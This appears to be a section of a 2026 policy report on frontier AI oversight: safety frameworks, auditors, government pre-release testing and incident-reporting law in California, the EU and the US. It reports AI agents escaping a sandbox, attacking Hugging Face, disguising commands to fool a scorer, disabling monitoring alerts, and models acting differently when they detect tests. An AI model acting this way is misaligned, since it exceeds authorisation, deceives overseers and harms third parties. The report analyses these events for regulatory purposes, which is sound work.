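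The rule would need to require a clear link between the attacks, such as the same operator or the same flaw. Without one, unrelated crimes committed with a popular model could together pass the threshold. For example, 50,000 frauds of $25,000 each add up to $1.25 billion. Legislators would also have to say whether lost business and repairs count. If they don't, the small-firm campaign could be treated as a single event and still total only $200 million.

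A critical-infrastructure test would instead depend on whether an attack disrupted an essential service, such as electricity, water or hospital care. It would cover the hospital attack without anyone having to count deaths or financial losses. One economic reason to treat these services differently is that, according to the Council of Economic Advisers, attacks on critical infrastructure firms may cause especially large losses elsewhere in the economy.

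The EU AI Act already uses such a test in its definition of a "serious incident", but the disruption must be "serious and irreversible". A three-day outage of a hospital's computers might not qualify, although the deaths would qualify separately. A better test would set a minimum length of outage or number of people affected, so that a brief failure of a water company's billing website would not count. It would still miss the attack on 200,000 small firms if they were mostly shops and restaurants, so legislators would need the aggregate-loss test as well.

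## Safety plans, audits and government testing before release

US law in December 2026 relies mainly on developers to judge whether their own models are safe to release. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but no state official approves the framework or tests the model. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. The federal government tests some models before release, but only with the developer's consent. The EU's Code of Practice requires more detailed evidence, although its signatories still make the first decision about release.

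| Scheme | Evidence | Who decides on release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer's own risk assessments | Developer | The developer sets its own standards |
| EU Code of Practice | Tests, risk scenarios and a report to the European Commission | Developer, under the Commission's supervision | The developer defines acceptable risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly outside audit, from 2028 | Developer | The developer hires the auditor |
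| FRONTIER Act (pending) | A yearly audit; for the very largest developers, continuing assessment by a licensed body | Developer, except in an emergency | Assessors may come to depend on the companies they assess |
| Executive Order 14409 | Government tests, with up to 30 days' access | Developer | Voluntary, with unpublished rules |
| September 2026 accord | Internal controls and an external audit | Developer | No penalties |
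| Senate draft | Not settled | Government could block a release | No published text |

### What California requires in a safety framework

In a safety framework, a developer states in advance which abilities it would treat as dangerous and how it would respond. SB 53 requires the framework to cover how the developer identifies those abilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased model weights from theft. The developer must also explain how it reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a page on a later law that also summarises SB 53, notes that the framework must describe the developer's approach to national and international standards and industry best practices. The developer does not have to adopt a particular standard.

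A developer must also post a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe any outside evaluations, but they do not have to commission any. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits.

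The developer therefore chooses both the tests and the pass mark. One company could promise to withhold a model that breaks into a test network on 10% of attempts, and another could set the figure at 50%. Neither figure would by itself breach the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) fairly describes the duties as ones of disclosure, reporting and transparency. Outsiders can read and criticise the standard, but the act does not set how strict it must be.

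California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own published plan, so promises that were once voluntary are now legally enforceable. This also gives developers a reason to promise little. A developer may relax its plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI said it would publicly acknowledge any such change.

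### Hacking and loss of control under the EU Code

The Code's chapter on safety and security sets out a longer procedure for the most advanced models. For hacking and loss of control, it works roughly as follows:

1. The developer identifies the risks. Every signatory to the chapter has to assess both dangers, along with weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation, even if it thinks its model is harmless.
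2. It writes scenarios. In one, criminals might use the model to find flaws in hospital software. In another, the model might copy its weights to an outside server or mislead staff who try to retrain it.
3. It tests the model. Evaluators should work with tools and resources that match those of a realistic attacker, and should guard against a model that hides its abilities during tests.
4. It compares the results with risk tiers that it defined in advance, mainly by what a model can do. It leaves a safety margin for errors and for later improvements.
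5. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards, restricts access or withholds the model, and then assesses the risk again.
6. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for going ahead, normally before release.

The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal while few organisations can test for advanced hacking.

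Developers have considerable freedom in deciding whether a model has reached a tier. Suppose a company defines its most dangerous hacking tier as the ability to take over a simulated corporate network without help, and its model succeeds in 3 of 20 runs. The company might conclude that the model has not reached the tier because it fails 85% of the time. But a criminal who could make 20 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.85^20).

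Loss of control is harder to put into tiers because it depends on a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. The agents that broke into Hugging Face disguised some of their commands, took orders from one another and carried on after writing that the attack was probably unauthorised, and a test of hacking skill alone would not have revealed any of this behaviour.

The AI Office can question a signatory's reasoning, and Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. EU officials can therefore check a developer's account in a way that California officials cannot. But the act does not require developers to get their approval before releasing a model.

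### OpenAI's decisions on its Astra models

Under its internal rules, OpenAI released one of its Astra models in 2026 and held back another. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported on 9 September that OpenAI had released Astra, the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI used such thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

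OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and wrote that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

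OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a company's own tests can stop the release of a valuable product. It is weaker evidence for laws that rely on such tests, because OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. If its managers had accepted the same results and released the product, California could have sued only if the release broke a commitment in OpenAI's published framework. OpenAI also made the decision two months after the Hugging Face attack, when it was under unusual public pressure to be careful.

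### Outside auditors

Outsiders can check a developer's procedures or the model itself. Auditors check procedures by reading records and interviewing staff to find out whether the company followed its plan. A company can pass this kind of audit even if its plan allows dangerous releases. Checking the model requires access to it, computing power and specialists in fields such as hacking.

A developer could release several generations of models before the Illinois audits begin in 2028, and several more between yearly audits. The FRONTIER Act would address this by requiring continuing assessment of the very largest developers. Assessors would need a licence, so the government could remove any who were too lenient. Lau and colleagues report that Rep. Trahan's rewrite would extend audits to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop new models with hardly any human input.

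California has started by regulating the auditors. AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 together with SB 813, creates a state registry. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", an assessment of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out the main conditions:

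- Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that could reasonably impair their objectivity.
- They may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months.
- Their reports must describe the deficiencies they found, the remedies and the limits of the audit.
- They must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

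SB 813 creates a higher, optional grade of auditor, the "independent verification organization", for bodies that show expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires a developer to hire either kind of auditor. Mondaq points out that an audit may help a company in court, because SB 813 makes the audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a model.

According to the bill's history on CalMatters, an earlier version of SB 813 went further by presuming that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified the model, unless the injured person could show otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier, an incentive that the final wording weakens but does not remove.

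Auditors who depend on a few rich clients may hesitate to criticise them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for other services. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an AI auditor that loses one client could lose much of its income. California's conflict-of-interest rules help, but the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor. A regulator could reduce this dependence by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee on all large developers.

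The software industry was divided over the two laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said separate Californian rules would further fragment regulation while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and called on Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who authored AB 1405, told CBS News that the industry could not be expected to "grade its own homework".

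Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. State officials must publish the criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, as Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports. Newsom also asked experts whether frontier developers should have verifiers working inside their laboratories. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists this among several proposals, along with outside verification of the safety documents that companies already file. On-site verifiers could see models long before release, but working beside the same staff every day could make it harder for them to stay independent.

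### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, the White House and six technology companies agreed on a voluntary version of internal control and outside audit, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks or enters systems in unintended ways;
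- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord covers training as well as release, so it nominally applies to incidents like those of the summer. The board committee also addresses a failure in the Hugging Face case, in which the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board, though the committee can act only on information it receives.

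NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and does not say who will choose the external auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding". He told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a commercial reason to expose one another's failures, but they rarely have access to one another's unreleased models, and they share an interest in avoiding a scandal that would lead to stricter laws.

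### Executive Order 14409

After Anthropic revealed how good Claude Mythos Preview was at finding flaws in software, officials initially considered a stricter federal testing scheme, in which government approval of new AI systems would be compulsory. Trump was due to sign an order in late May 2026 but called off the ceremony, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and worried that it would hurt the US in its competition with China. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that the final order, signed on 2 June, emphasised voluntary participation and cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30.

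Once the National Security Agency (NSA) has used the classified benchmark to designate a "covered frontier model", the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", according to the order's text on the White House website. The developer and the government jointly choose these partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the partners' early access, although some news reports describe them as running up to public release.

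The order gives defenders a head start. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs water plants, the agencies and partners can use it to find and fix those flaws before criminals have the same tool. A related clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. Thirty days may be enough to find many flaws, but it is probably too short for every small hospital or utility to install the patches.

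The order does not specify what should happen if a model performs alarmingly well. It expressly rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models, so the government cannot refuse a release under it, and the developer decides what to do about a bad result. Congress could still pass a law requiring approval.

A developer can refuse to hand over its model, but not the designation that comes before it. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, said the NSA applies this label using a benchmark that developers can't see or contest, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The order attaches no penalty to the label, though customers and insurers might still react to it.

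The NSA's scheme is separate from the Commerce Department's testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May.

### The unpublished rules

The White House did not plan to release its framework for carrying out the order, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who attended briefings. They told Axios, in *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that it covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and "national security risks" but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and a detailed log of who used it.

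The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Testing before release would be most useful for these models, because a developer cannot recall weights once they are public. However, the strongest closed models usually reach new abilities first, and restrictions on publishing weights would be harder to defend under the First Amendment.

Officials showed companies in the scheme the final framework at a meeting in August but did not let them scan or photograph it. Axios reported a month later that the companies were relying on memory for the rules and still did not know how to submit a model to the government or who would review it. One source said the government was in effect telling companies that they would know when they were making a frontier model.

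The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the country should rely on verifiable evidence about AI rather than faith in institutions.

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that there is a security reason to classify the tests but objects to the lack of any outside check. The executive order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

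Secrecy matters most in the choice of trusted partners, because a bank or security company that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors gains a commercial advantage as well as a chance to repair its systems. Critics cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that the order gives officials a say in which firms get early access. The government could publish its criteria for choosing partners without revealing anything about the hacking tests. Each additional partner also gives intruders another way to reach the model, as happened through the contractor's credentials in the Mythos case.

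### What a test can miss

The UK institute, AISI, has tested frontier models before release for longer than most governments have. In late 2024, it and its US counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 under voluntary agreements. The developer and the government can use the results, but AISI does not license models. Its tests are more independent than a developer's own, but they still depend on what access the developer gives and for how long.

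Independent testers face the same statistical limits as everyone else. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of network on 2% of attempts. If testers try 30 times, the probability that they never see a success is:

0.98^30 ≈ 0.55

Testers would more often than not report that the model cannot do the task. After release, users who made 10,000 attempts could expect about 200 successes.

Running more attempts reduces uncertainty about a model's success rate, but slowly. If a model fails in all of n independent attempts, testers can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 3/n. After 300 failures, for example, the rate could still be as high as 1%. This calculation also assumes that attackers would use the same methods as the testers. Attackers might have better tools, more computing power or a way to make many agents work together, all of which would raise the success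 rate.

A model may also behave differently when it believes it is being tested. In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code after concluding that it was in a simulation, while an experimental Claude model stopped when it found that its target was real. Conversely, a model could behave well only because it recognised a test. Evaluators can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, though that reasoning may be incomplete or misleading.

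The tests can be dangerous too. Evaluators usually switch off safeguards to measure a model's full ability, which is how agents at both OpenAI and AISI came to attack real systems in July. A law that required more hacking tests without setting containment standards could cause more break-ins.

### Models that developers use before release

A test just before release cannot prevent harm that happens during development. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission during a training run in May 2026, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face two months later was an internal research model. Executive Order 14409 would have done little about either, because it counts its 30 days back from a planned release. A developer that never planned to release a model would have no reason to start the process.

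The White House has widened this gap. According to Axios, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing late makes sense for judging the product customers will get, since further training can change a model's abilities. But by then the developer's staff and agents may have used the model for months.

SB 53 goes further by requiring a large developer's framework to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months, but the state does not test the model itself. In Europe, signatories to the Code commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, with lighter checks at points they set in advance. But a model that a company uses only for internal processes can fall outside the AI Act if those processes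 are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

Internal use matters more as developers use AI to build AI. If an unreleased model helps to design its successor, hidden faults could carry over before anyone outside the company has examined either model. On 18 November 2026, Newsom published recommendations that would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would let California cap recursive self-improvement. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state, not the companies, would set the baseline standards. Testing during training would be more intrusive than testing before release and would raise the risk of leaks, but it could have caught the problems of May before the attack in July.

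### Whether tests should be binding

Opponents of compulsory testing stress speed. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, as saying that "every day counts" in the AI race. Sacks called the shorter federal review a "game changer" because companies can carry it out alongside their other preparations for release. He also said that the scheme should apply only to models with a real jump in hacking ability, not to every new version.

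His point about the length of the review is a good one. If a developer finished a new model every 60 days, a 90-day review would still be under way when the next model was ready. A 30-day review could run alongside the company's own final tests. This is a reason to keep reviews short and well staffed, and a compulsory review could be just as short.

The claim that American companies can't risk any delay has looked weaker since September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier models. According to TheWrap, OpenAI's Sam Altman, xAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis backed him. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but it would lose less if a rule slowed its American rivals too. The strongest argument against delay is still that such a rule would not slow developers in China.

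Another advantage of voluntary schemes is that officials can change a test without waiting for Congress when models improve. A statute could keep much of this flexibility by requiring a test and letting an expert agency decide what it contains. Unpublished rules also give the government flexibility, and Hickok warns that an administration could use them to intervene in particular companies.

Supporters of binding rules point to the companies' record. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for government standards, compulsory independent audits and checks on models before internal or public use. In October, Sen. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed enforceable standards and continuous independent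 testing, according to Krishnan (2026). Newsom has moved in the same direction since 2024, when he vetoed a stricter bill partly because it applied stringent standards based on a model's size, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting.

The Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would set the strictest rules on release. Stan reports that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that the government could block certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

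How often the government could use this power cannot be known without a published text, but it would depend largely on who had to prove what. If officials had to show that a model was unsafe, a weak test or a lack of access could let a dangerous model through. If the developer had to show that its model was safe, 300 failed hacking attempts would still leave a success rate of up to 1% possible, and a cautious official could always ask for more testing. A workable law would therefore need to set the acceptable level of risk, the minimum amount of testing and a deadline for the decision.

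## Reporting incidents to the government

Incident reporting laws require AI developers to tell a government agency when something goes seriously wrong, so that officials can learn from smaller failures before a disaster. Developers know far more than governments about how their models behave, and they have commercial reasons to keep embarrassing failures quiet. California, New York and Illinois require reports of "critical safety incidents", but they define the term so narrowly that OpenAI may not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

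Reports also give lawmakers evidence about what else to regulate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) points out that lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed.

Public sources are a poor substitute for reports from developers. ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. The two counts probably use different definitions, but OpenAI's alleged total is still more than twice the database's total for all companies.

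### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain. A developer must report:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
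- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Deception is the only kind of incident that developers must report before anyone has been harmed. If a foreign government stole the weights of a developer's best model, the developer would often have no duty to tell the state.

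Legislators had considered broader rules. According to a report cited in ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*, California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required developers to report all incidents, and New York's draft covered potential risks of serious harm before any incident occurred. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes California's final law as a compromise after the veto.

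California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires a report to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Developers may amend a report if they learn more later, but they don't have to.

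New York's deadline is 72 hours, and reports go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Only California's law was in force in July, so it alone could have applied to the Hugging Face attack.

In California, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but do not face this penalty.

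### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

Nobody was killed or injured in the attack, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI therefore had to report the attack only if it met every part of the deception category.

This reporting criterion requires that the agents deceived OpenAI in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible, because the agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the tasks, and it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide what they did.

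Later evidence makes deception more likely but does not settle the legal point. The agents disguised some of their commands, apparently to fool the automatic scorer, but a program that grades answers is arguably neither a control nor a monitor. The agents certainly defeated a control when they left the sandbox, but by exploiting a software flaw, not by misleading anyone. Bailey (2026) notes in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that Hugging Face also found decoy activity. That may have deceived Hugging Face, but the law counts only deception against the developer.

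The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this as excluding evaluations like OpenAI's. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking inside a sandbox, not deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading better fits the statute, which excludes only tests designed to elicit "this behavior". On the broader reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost any incident that happened during a test.

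Finally, the attack must have demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest requirement to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible damage, and an attack with limited financial harm is far less severe than mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. California could answer that the definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and that hundreds of agents had just carried one out. But a developer could argue that the risk had not "increased" because its previous models already posed much the same risk.

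Even if a court were 70% likely to accept each of these three points, and the points were independent, it would have only about a 34% chance of accepting all three (0.7^3). The law also applies only to incidents involving frontier models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that public data do not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the breach had passed the threshold of 10^26 operations.

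Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, says the attack would not have triggered reporting in any of the three states. Arnold and Llerena's more cautious conclusion is better, because the deception category is vague enough for a state to make a serious case that OpenAI had to report.

Because of the deadline, a developer may also have to decide whether its model was deceptive before it has finished reading the transcripts. OpenAI and Hugging Face realised on 20 July that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. If that counted as the date of discovery, a report would have been due by 4 August, but OpenAI did not publish its technical report until 26 August. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to produce information such as whether a model was deceptive, so the duty to report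 should not depend on the developer already having it.

A later case fits the deception category better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Disabling a monitor subverts monitoring, and the agents were in internal use, but California would still have to prove deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

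OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack anyway, and a spokesperson said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities. But Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, says OpenAI did not disclose two earlier incidents, its agents' activity on a German wiki and the RubyGems attack, until outside researchers found them. Without a clear duty to report, the public mostly learns about incidents that a victim has already noticed or that a company chooses to disclose.

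### The EU's serious incidents, and the lack of a federal duty

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

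Read literally, this definition would also have excused OpenAI. The Institute for Law & AI finds that only harm to property could plausibly apply, and that the act seems to mean physical property. The definition fits models badly because legislators wrote it for AI systems with a specific purpose, then reused it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not help because, according to Freshfields, it covers only high-risk systems.

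The Commission has tried to close the gap through interpretation. Its guidelines for general-purpose models count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and so does the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, though neither document binds a court. The guidelines' examples include a model copying out its own weights, which suggests that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code gives signatories five days to send a first report on such a breach and requires updates at least every four weeks until they resolve it.

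OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but did not report the RubyGems attack. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

The EU rules are also weak on unreleased models, because the AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market. OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, shortly before agents reached Hugging Face's servers. The institute argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the act, including the internal model's part. If only the internal model had taken part, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting the incident.

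No US federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight* (2026) noted in September. The pending FRONTIER Act would add this requirement, but its sponsors are still revising it. If the final bill requires actual harm or proof of deception for an incident to be reportable, the same doubts would arise about an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

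A federal law could also replace reports to California. The state's emergency office may designate a federal reporting rule that is equivalent to the state's or stricter, and a developer could then comply with the state's rule by following the federal one. The federal rule would not have to require reports to California, so state officials might depend on federal officials to share the reports they receive.

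### Proposals to widen the duty

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of the events most likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. These include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and security failures. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but other events could require one too.

The Institute for Law & AI has proposed amendments to California's law that take this approach. Developers would have to report theft of unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and damage to critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone was harmed. Staff can observe these events, so a developer would not have to estimate catastrophic risk before reporting. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify, as would a sandbox escape after which the agents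 did nothing further.

The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including models in training and those below the compute threshold. This would remove the uncertainty about OpenAI's internal model and cover small models that become dangerous as training methods improve. California currently encourages, but does not require, reports about models below the threshold.

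Some risks build up without any single incident. Large developers already send California summaries of their assessments of internal use, but they choose which assessments to do, so a developer can limit what it reports by doing fewer of them. The institute would replace the summaries with quarterly reports on every category of catastrophic risk and on the use of AI to automate AI research. If a risk rose substantially above the last reported level, the developer would have 24 hours to update the state.

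The emergency office could also add new kinds of incident by regulation. Arnold and Llerena point out that some events will become less informative once experts understand them, so the office needs the power to remove incidents from the list too. A legislature could limit these powers to the reporting rules, so that the office could not use them to regulate how companies build models.

California's government has adopted part of this agenda. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom asked for a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include a range of loss-of-control incidents. The resulting state report recommended wider reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that the deadline would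 be 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. These changes need legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Objections to wider reporting

Reporting takes staff away from containing an incident, and a short deadline makes this worse. OpenAI published a technical report 36 days after its announcement, which suggests that companies could not send a full explanation within 48 hours. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when rapid reporting would interfere with containment, companies could send a simple notice first and a fuller report once the incident is over. This would solve most of the problem, because a notice with the four items California requires should take only hours.

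A broad definition could also overwhelm officials with trivial reports. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If a developer ran 100,000 tests a month, an agent broke a rule in 1% of them, and each case required a report, the state would receive 1,000 reports a month from that company alone.

Reporting requirements should depend on the type of event. A developer could report each time an agent reaches an outside system without permission, and give quarterly totals for cheating that stays inside the sandbox. Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs found break-ins at only three organisations, which suggests that individual reports would be manageable. The institute's proposal also includes near misses and other events that the developer considers important to public safety. Leaving that judgment to the developer limits the number of reports, but a reluctant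 developer could decide that very few events qualify.

Companies also worry that reports will leak, which might reveal how a model works or expose a software flaw that nobody has fixed. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the emergency office must consider trade secrets and security before sharing the reports. From 2027, the office will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year. No law can guarantee that an agency's systems are secure, so first reports should leave out working attack code.

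California's secrecy rules may be too strict. Officials can share incident reports with the governor, legislators, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not with other developers exposed to the same failure. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all had break-ins during tests supplied by the same outside company, Irregular. A confidential alert after the first case could have led the other companies to check their internet connections.

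However, nobody could have sent that alert in time, because Anthropic did not notice its April break-in until late July. The most serious objection is that the duty to report begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that never checks its logs has nothing to report. Anthropic found its cases because it chose to search, and widening the reporting duty without other changes could discourage such searches.

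The Institute for Law & AI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and to keep the evidence for five years. Officials could compel testimony and examine the systems involved. Employees can also expose a company that ignores incidents, and California's panel of experts recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former staff. These measures would make it harder for companies to claim ignorance, but would not give them a positive reason to report incidents.

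### Near-miss reporting in aviation

One solution, used in aviation, is to protect people who report their own mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

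The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send reports to NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules and removes names before sharing what it learns. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

The Institute for Law & AI suggests a similar "safe harbor" for AI developers in Europe. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, a report to the AI Office is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it does not currently protect a company from sanctions either. The institute also proposes a milder version, in which the AI Office would treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and focus on monitoring rather than punishing them.

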